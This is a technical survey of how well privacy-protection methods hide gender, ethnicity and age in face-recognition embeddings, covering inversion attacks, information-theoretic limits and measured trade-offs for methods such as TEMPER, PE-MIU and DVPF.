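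A single plausible reconstruction is not evidence for or against leakage. The tester needs to reconstruct the faces of many people who were not in the decoder's training data, run an attribute classifier on the results, and measure its balanced accuracy against the people's true labels. As a baseline, the tester can replace each person's embedding with that of another randomly chosen person, which preserves the generator's tendencies but breaks the link to the true person. Running the same classifier on the original photographs shows how well it could do with perfect reconstructions.

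### The 2023 inversion of shuffled embeddings

Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023), in *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, tried to invert embeddings protected by PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of coordinates. They trained a convolutional decoder on unprotected embeddings from one dataset, then gave it shuffled embeddings of 2,942 people from LFW, half women and half men, with one photograph each. They passed the reconstructed faces through the encoder again and used three support vector machines to predict gender from the resulting embeddings. They ran the test with two encoders, ArcFace and ElasticFace.

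In the main experiment, every embedding had its own random shuffle. The table gives the range of gender accuracy across the three classifiers and the share of reconstructions that matched the original person at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Numbers per block | Gender, ArcFace | Gender, ElasticFace | Identity match, ArcFace | Identity match, ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 81–89% | 84–88% | 100% | 99.6% |
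| 128 | 55–57% | 63–64% | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| 64 | 52–53% | 57–58% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 32 | 49–50% | 52–55% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 49–50% | 51–52% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled everyone's embedding in the same way. When the shuffle swapped only two of the eight blocks of 64 values, 98.0% of the ElasticFace reconstructions and 89.0% of the ArcFace ones matched the original person. When it moved all eight blocks, fewer than 0.1% matched. These rates are for identity, and the study gives no equivalent figures for gender.

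The results from the fixed shuffles largely explain the matches in the main experiment. Four blocks of 128 values have 24 possible orders. One leaves every block in place, six swap two blocks, eight move three and nine move all four. With ArcFace, the fixed-shuffle match rates were 60.6% for two moved blocks, 8.8% for three and almost zero for four. Averaging over the 24 orders predicts a match rate of about 22%, close to the 19.2% measured. The decoder seems to have succeeded mainly when the random shuffle left at least half the blocks in place.

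This is expected, because the decoder was trained only on unprotected embeddings and so processed each number in a shuffled embedding as if it were still in its original place. The gender classifiers were also trained only on unprotected embeddings of original photographs, so low gender accuracy is weak evidence about what shuffled embeddings contain. A fixed shuffle of all the blocks defeated this decoder almost completely, but it would offer hardly any protection against one trained on shuffled embeddings, because a network can learn a fixed reordering of its inputs.

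Matching against labelled lookalikes had already recovered gender from embeddings shuffled by PE-MIU, so shuffling does not remove the information.

Han and colleagues trained their network on protected embeddings. One of the methods they attacked, MLP-Hash, passes each embedding through a randomly weighted network and converts the result to binary values. When everyone shared the same random weights, the four recognition models accepted an average of 66% of the reconstructed faces, compared with 83% for unprotected embeddings from the same encoder. With PolyProtect, which used different parameters for each person, the average was about 20%.

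### Mapping protected inputs back to ordinary embeddings

*FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first recovers a standard embedding rather than a photograph. It attacks three methods that protect a face before the server computes its embedding. MinusFace and PartialFace remove and scramble parts of the image, and DecoyFace sends altered intermediate features.

The attack uses two copies of an ArcFace encoder. The teacher t stays fixed and receives the original photograph x. The student s receives the protected version P(x) and learns to produce the teacher's embedding by minimising

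$$1-\cos\left(s(P(x)),\,t(x)\right).$$

The researchers trained the student on photographs of 30,000 people and tested it on 2,000 others. The generator Arc2Face then produced a new face from each recovered embedding, and two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon's, compared each new face with the original photograph. As a baseline, the researchers trained U-Nets, networks that convert the protected input directly into a picture.

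| Attack and judge | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLinkGen, accepted by Face++ | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% |
| FaceLinkGen, accepted by Amazon | 99.4% | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| Improved U-Net, accepted by Face++ | 99.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Original U-Net, accepted by Face++ | 0.0% | 0.8% | – |

In a harder test, which compared the generated face with a different photograph of the same person, Amazon's service accepted 78.4% of the faces for MinusFace, 89.0% for PartialFace and 41.9% for DecoyFace, compared with 92.6% for unprotected embeddings. Guo and colleagues tested their own rebuilt version of DecoyFace because no public code was available, but its main measurements were close to the original ones.

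A failed reconstruction, like a failed probe, does not put an upper limit on the information in an embedding. The MinusFace and PartialFace papers reported that their protected images resisted U-Net inversion. Guo and colleagues reproduced this failure with the original training recipe, which gave nearly uniform pictures. When they added a normalisation step to the network and switched to a better optimiser, acceptance rose from almost zero to almost 100% on the same protected images.

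Even the improved U-Net failed on DecoyFace because it produced an image of the decoy person, as intended. Yet the student model recovered most identities from the same protected features.

In the appendix of FaceLinkGen, Guo and colleagues test attributes directly by attaching a small classifier to the student and training the combined network on FairFace to predict gender, race and age band. The unprotected baseline uses the teacher with the same kind of classifier.

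| Input | Gender | Race, seven groups | Age band | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.3% | 71.3% | 60.3% | 4.4 years |
| PartialFace | 93.5% | 68.6% | 56.6% | 4.9 years |
| MinusFace | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 5.3 years |
| DecoyFace | 89.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 5.7 years |

All three attributes remained almost as predictable as they were from unprotected photographs. Random guessing among seven equally common racial groups would be right about 14% of the time. These are probe results, because the classifier was not run on regenerated faces. Guo and colleagues report that the attributes are also visible in the regenerated faces, but did not count how often the faces had the right gender, race or age.

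The DecoyFace result shows that decoded images can mislead a tester about leakage. Someone who used only the U-Net would have seen clear faces of the wrong people, but a classifier could predict gender from the same features with 89.4% accuracy.

### Why pixel error does not measure attribute leakage

Researchers often measure reconstruction by pixel error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. It gives every pixel equal weight, but an attribute may account for only a small part of the variation between photographs.

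Suppose an image has 100 pixels. One is +1 for women and −1 for men, who are equally common. The other 99 record details unrelated to gender, and each varies independently with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Three decoders reconstruct the image:

| Decoder | Gender pixel | Other 99 pixels | Pixel error | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact | All 0 | 0.99 | 100% |
| B | 0 | Exact | 0.01 | 50% |
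| C | 0 | All 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

Decoder A loses 99% of the variation in the image but keeps gender perfectly. Its pixel error is almost the same as decoder C's, which outputs the same blank image for everyone. Decoder B has almost no pixel error, yet its output reveals nothing about gender.

Decoder A is plausible. If an embedding revealed only gender, the decoder with the lowest squared error would output the average woman's face for every woman and the average man's face for every man. Both faces would be blurred and useless for recognising anyone, but the gender of each would be obvious.

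Pixel error can also be high when a reconstruction succeeds. Arc2Face generates faces with random poses and expressions, so they don't line up with the original photographs pixel by pixel, even when Face++ accepts 98% of them as the same person.

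## Why an embedding that identifies people also tells their gender and ethnicity

Removal methods try to take gender or ethnicity out of an embedding while keeping identity. But in most face datasets, a person's identity determines both labels, because each person has the same gender and ethnicity labels in all their photographs. Anyone who can identify a person from an embedding can therefore look up that person's gender and ethnicity.

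### From identity to attribute

Let R be the protected embedding, Y the person's identity and C the attribute. If recognition is perfect, R determines Y. Since Y determines C, R also determines C, so the uncertainty about C given R, written H(C | R), is zero. If the embedding were blind to the attribute, H(C | R) would equal H(C), which is above zero if at least two values of the attribute occur. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that an embedding that identifies everyone can't be blind to the attribute.

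The same reasoning gives a limit for imperfect recognition. An observer who is unsure of someone's gender must be at least as unsure who that person is, so H(Y | R) is at least H(C | R). For a blind embedding, H(C | R) is H(C), and therefore

$$I(Y;R)\;\le\;H(Y)-H(C).$$

For example, it takes 10 bits to identify one of 1,024 equally likely people. If half of them are women, an embedding that reveals nothing about gender can contain at most 9 of those bits. An encoder could reach this limit by pairing each woman with a different man and giving both the same embedding. An observer could then narrow any embedding down to two people, but could only guess which of them it was.

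Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, use the term "fundamental leakage" for what the correct answer to a task reveals by itself about an attribute. When the task is identification, the correct answer reveals gender completely. They also prove a more general result for tasks whose labels are uncertain, such as judging whether someone is smiling. If a representation improves accuracy on the task by some factor over guessing, an attacker can use it to predict some other attribute with at least the same improvement. But the theorem doesn't specify which attribute, and in its simplest version the attribute can be almost the same as the task label, so the argument from identity is more informative about gender and ethnicity.

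### What the argument leaves open

Verification systems don't need perfect identification. The 1,024 people form 523,776 different-person pairs, of which only 512 share an embedding. A system that accepts identical embeddings would accept every same-person comparison and have a false match rate of 0.098%, just under one in a thousand. A strictly blind encoder could therefore, in principle, reach a true match rate of 100% at a false match rate of 10⁻³. The unavoidable loss of accuracy appears only at stricter thresholds, and it shrinks as the population grows. To work on people it had never seen, though, the encoder would need a rule for pairing women's faces with men's.

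The argument also depends on whether the attacker already has a labelled embedding of the target. If so, the attacker can match the two embeddings and read the label, which succeeds as often as the system's own recognition does. Öztürk and colleagues therefore measure leakage only for people for whom the attacker has no such embedding. For them, an embedding that identifies everyone might still reveal nothing about gender, just as a random serial number reveals nothing about its owner.

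Age at the time of the photograph escapes the argument because it varies within a person. If an embedding determines identity, it contains at least as much information about age A as identity does:

$$I(A;R)\;\ge\;I(A;Y)=H(A)-H(A\mid Y).$$

Identity always reveals the full entropy of the gender label, but it may reveal nothing about age. Suppose there are four equally common age bands. If everyone appears equally often in all four bands, identity reveals nothing about the age in a particular photograph. If each person appears equally often in only two bands, identity reveals one of the two bits needed to specify the band. If the dataset has a single photograph of each person, identity determines age just as it determines gender. An attacker who knows when a photograph was taken can also calculate the person's age from their date of birth.

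An embedding could identify people perfectly without revealing their age if it were the same for every photograph of a person and everyone's photographs had the same distribution of ages. But probes can predict age from the embeddings of current encoders.

### The privacy funnel

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) states the trade-off as an optimisation problem. Let X be the original embedding, or the photograph itself. The designer looks for a rule, possibly a random one, that turns X into R and solves

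$$\max\; I(X;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(C;R)\le\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the amount of leakage the designer will tolerate. This reverses an older problem, the information bottleneck, in which R should contain as little as possible about X while keeping information about another variable.

The chain rule of information theory shows how much R can keep. Because the rule uses only X,

$$I(X;R)=I(C;R)+I(X;R\mid C)\;\le\;I(C;R)+H(X\mid C).$$

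If R leaks nothing about the attribute, it can therefore keep at most H(X | C), the entropy of the image given the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives this limit and shows that a method reaches it if R and the attribute together determine X. Every bit R keeps beyond the limit adds at least one bit of leakage.

The paper also shows that keeping u bits about X never requires leaking more than u · I(C;X)/H(X) bits about the attribute. A crude method achieves this by storing the original embedding for a random share of people and a blank for the rest. Keeping half of the information this way leaks half of what X reveals about the attribute.

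If the photograph X determines the attribute C, then H(X | C) = H(X) − H(C). Under the best possible rule, erasing gender perfectly therefore removes at most one bit, and erasing four-group ethnicity at most two, from a photograph that may contain hundreds. But the remaining bits might describe lighting rather than identity. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (August 2026) instead measures usefulness by how much information the representation R keeps about a separate task variable, which for faces would be identity. A representation that ignores X always satisfies the privacy condition, but it keeps no information about the task.

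*On Perfect Privacy* (2017) describes cases in which R can be independent of the attribute only if it is also independent of X. For example, if X is a single bit that matches the person's gender 90% of the time, any rule that treats the two values of X differently will treat women and men differently on average. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) excludes such cases from its definition of perfect privacy, which requires R to contain some information about X and none about the attribute.

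### An example with four people

Suppose an encoder produces one fixed embedding for each of four people, Anna, Beth, Carl and Dan, and each appears in a quarter of the photographs. The original embedding X has an entropy of 2 bits, or 1 bit given gender. A removal method can reach this 1-bit limit by giving Anna and Carl code 1 and Beth and Dan code 2. Each code is equally likely to belong to a woman or a man, but someone who knows both the code and the person's gender can tell exactly who it is.

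Now suppose Carl appears in three quarters of the men's photographs and Dan in one quarter. The old rule leaks gender, because 60% of the photographs with code 1 now show men. Any other fixed rule either leaks gender or gives everyone the same code. The limit is now ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.91 bits. A random rule with three codes reaches this limit, although *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that methods can't reach it when the groups' distributions differ in this way. The table gives the share of each gender's photographs that the random rule assigns to each code.

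| Person | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All women | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Carl | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All men | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The codes have the same distribution for women and men, so gender can't be inferred from a code. A code and a gender together identify one person, so the rule keeps the full 0.91 bits, which is as much information as the theory allows. The rule would still work badly for verification, because two photographs of Beth get the same code only half the time.

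### Applying the idea to faces

Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel*, applied the funnel to face recognition. Their method, DVPF, trains networks to maximise an estimate of I(X;R) minus a weight α times an estimate of I(C;R). They proposed two ways to estimate the leakage. One trains a network to predict the attribute from the protected embedding, which has the same weakness as any co-trained classifier. The other starts from the identity

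$$I(C;R)=I(X;R)-H(X\mid C)+H(X\mid C,R)$$

and uses networks to compute upper bounds on the first and last terms. This can guide training, because the middle term doesn't depend on the method. But the middle term is also unknown, so the sum of the two bounds doesn't show how much information has leaked. The results in the 2024 paper use only the classifier-based estimate. In an extended version, Razeghi and colleagues also define a generative funnel, which releases synthetic data instead of an embedding.

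An identity code that identified everyone would also determine their gender and ethnicity, so it couldn't literally encode only identity. *ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless describes a method that turns an embedding into one code that "encodes only identity information" and another for the attribute. The method then replaces the attribute code with an average and decodes the two codes into a new embedding.

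ASPECD extends PFRNet to attributes with more than two classes. Öztürk and colleagues used ASPECD's way of comparing several groups in their rebuilt PFRNet, which failed to remove ethnicity without ruining recognition. They did not test ASPECD itself.

### How TEMPER works

TEMPER is simple once trained. It multiplies the original embedding x by a matrix W, adds a vector b and scales the result to length 1:

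$$r(x)=\frac{Wx+b}{\lVert Wx+b\rVert}.$$

The shortened embedding has k numbers instead of 512. It already supports recognition at the start of training because W and b initially give the k leading principal components.

Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{rec}}+100\,L_{\text{rel}}-\lambda\,\bar H+L_{\text{KL}}.$$

H̄ is the average entropy of the co-trained classifier's predictions, λ is the privacy weight, and L_rec is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. L_KL limits the information in the decoder's two inputs, the noisy embedding and the attribute code. The operator discards the classifier, the decoder and the attribute code after training.

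The term L_rel, which Öztürk and colleagues call relational, is the average over same-person pairs of

$$\left(r(x)\cdot r(x')-x\cdot x'\right)^2.$$

This loss term keeps the similarity of two photographs of the same person close to its original value. Without it, the easiest way to hide an attribute might be to give everyone the same embedding. Suppose two photographs of a person originally have a similarity of 0.7. If all embeddings become identical, the similarity rises to 1, and the squared difference of 0.09, multiplied by 100, adds 9 to the loss. This is more than the reduction from hiding gender completely from the classifier, which is at most 2.1 when λ is 3.

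Öztürk and colleagues tested the relational term by adding it to a version of TEMPER that used 42 dimensions and had no autoencoder or stored earlier batches. At a false match rate of 10⁻³, the term raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% for gender, with a privacy weight of 30, and from 41.0% to 83.9% for ethnicity, with a weight of 3.

### The measured trade-off

The 2026 comparison shows how well each method preserves recognition at a given level of leakage. Without removal, the system accepts 97.6% of same-person comparisons on IJB-C at a false match rate of 10⁻³, and probes reach 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity. For each method, the table gives the highest true match rate of any setting that keeps leakage within the limit. A dash means no setting does. FaRM, a method designed for text, trains a network to spread out the embeddings within each attribute class.

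| Method | Gender ≤ 52.5% | Gender ≤ 60% | Ethnicity ≤ 27.5% | Ethnicity ≤ 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading principal components | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 82.2% |
| Randomly chosen dimensions | 4.0% | 69.1% | 31.5% | 79.0% |
| IVE | – | 79.3% | – | 78.5% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 80.8% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | – | 94.6% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | – | 79.9% |
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 95.0% |

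TEMPER keeps the most recognition in every column. At the near-chance gender threshold of 52.5%, it keeps 82.4%, compared with 76.7% for FaRM, the best earlier method. Resampling the people in the test set gave a 95% interval of 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points for this lead. No setting of LEACE, INLP, SensitiveNets or PASS reduces gender leakage to 70% or below.

A true match rate of 82.4% is still low for a working system, which would reject 17.6% of same-person comparisons instead of 2.4%, about seven times as many. At a false match rate of 10⁻⁴, the same setting accepts only 71.0% of them, compared with 96.3% without removal. If gender leakage may reach 60%, a little more than in this setting, TEMPER keeps a true match rate of 94.2%.

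Recognition accuracy falls much more on RFW, which compares single photographs, whereas IJB-C often pools several images of a person. At the setting that gives 82.4% on IJB-C, TEMPER accepts only 27.8% of same-person pairs on RFW at a false match rate of 10⁻³, down from 96.8%. The RFW figure is less precise because only 12 different-person pairs set the threshold. But two further training runs gave 26.2% and 29.5%, so the drop is not limited to one run.

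The additional rejections also affect women more than men. At the 94.2% setting, the system wrongly rejected 7.8% of women's comparisons and 4.5% of men's. But the false match rate for women fell from 1.8 times the rate for men to 1.1 times.

### Comparing with a shorter embedding

Before crediting a method with removing an attribute, a researcher needs to know what effect shortening the embedding has by itself. The first two rows of the table show this effect with label-free controls.

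The controls beat several published methods. With gender leakage of at most 60%, the leading principal components keep a true match rate of 82.3%, higher than IVE, Multi-IVE or FaRM. Between 54.6% and 91.0% gender leakage, for nearly every setting of DVPF, IVE, Multi-IVE and PASS, some control does at least as well on both leakage and recognition, and better on at least one. The choice of dimensions matters little. At the same length, randomly chosen coordinates come within 6 percentage points of the principal components on the true match rate and within 5 on leakage.

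Comparing methods with the same number of dimensions can be misleading. With 128 dimensions left, Multi-IVE leaks much less about gender than the leading 128 principal components (75.2% against 93.4%), but 42 principal components leak even less and give better recognition. A fair comparison uses a control with the same leakage, regardless of how many dimensions it has.

By this test, TEMPER gains from the labels. With 42 dimensions and a privacy weight of 3, it has a true match rate of 92.1% and a gender leakage of 54.5%, compared with 92.0% and 70.7% for the same number of principal components. With a different encoder, IResNet100, training lowered leakage from 65.6% to 53.7%, also at 42 dimensions. The controls are almost useless for gender when leakage is near chance, because they have to discard nearly everything.

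Shortening the embedding to 22 dimensions still accounts for about 86% of the reduction in leakage at TEMPER's best near-chance setting for gender. It also accounts for all of the loss of recognition, since 22 principal components without training already have a true match rate of 82.3%.

### When everyone looks alike

A method can also bring leakage down to chance level by making all embeddings nearly identical, as the rebuilt PFRNet did. Öztürk and colleagues detect this representation collapse by comparing the similarity scores of same-person pairs with those of different-person pairs. The table includes two settings of DVPF, run from its public code.

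| Setting | Gap between the average similarities | True match rate | Gender leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.741 | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| TEMPER, 22 dimensions, λ = 10 | 0.743 | 82.2% | 51.1% |
| DVPF, α = 10 | 0.055 | 8.2% | at most 52.5% |
| DVPF, α = 100 | 0.000 | below 0.1% | 50.5% |

At α = 100, same-person and different-person pairs both had an average similarity of 0.995, so the embeddings could not be used to recognise anyone. Reporting only the gender score of 50.5% would make this setting look like an excellent way to remove gender information.

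Similarity scores can be high without collapse. If every same-person pair scored above 0.999 and every different-person pair below 0.990, a threshold between those values would separate the two groups perfectly. The true match rate at a low false match rate is therefore a better check for collapse than the average similarity, and a leakage figure means little without that rate.

### Attackers who know the same population

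The leakage figures in the tables come from probes trained on VGGFace2. Someone who steals an operator's database might be able to label part of it, for instance by recognising public figures, and train a probe on that part. To simulate this, Öztürk and colleagues trained probes on half the people in each test set and tested them on the other half.

Gender prediction stayed near chance in the setting with the 82.4% true match rate. In another setting, with 42 dimensions and a privacy weight of 30, it rose from 51.7% to 53.6%, slightly above the threshold.

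Ethnicity leakage rose above the near-chance threshold of 27.5% in every TEMPER setting tested, and the two lowest results were 28.7% and 30.0%. The claim that TEMPER keeps a 79.6% true match rate with ethnicity near chance therefore holds only against attackers trained on VGGFace2.

TEMPER's 95.0% in the last column of the trade-off table comes from its 128-dimension setting, whose ethnicity leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4% under such probes. The higher figure is far above the column's 40% limit and exceeds the leakage of the PE-MIU, FaRM and Multi-IVE settings in the same column. TEMPER's narrow lead over PE-MIU there therefore depends on which people the attacker can learn from.
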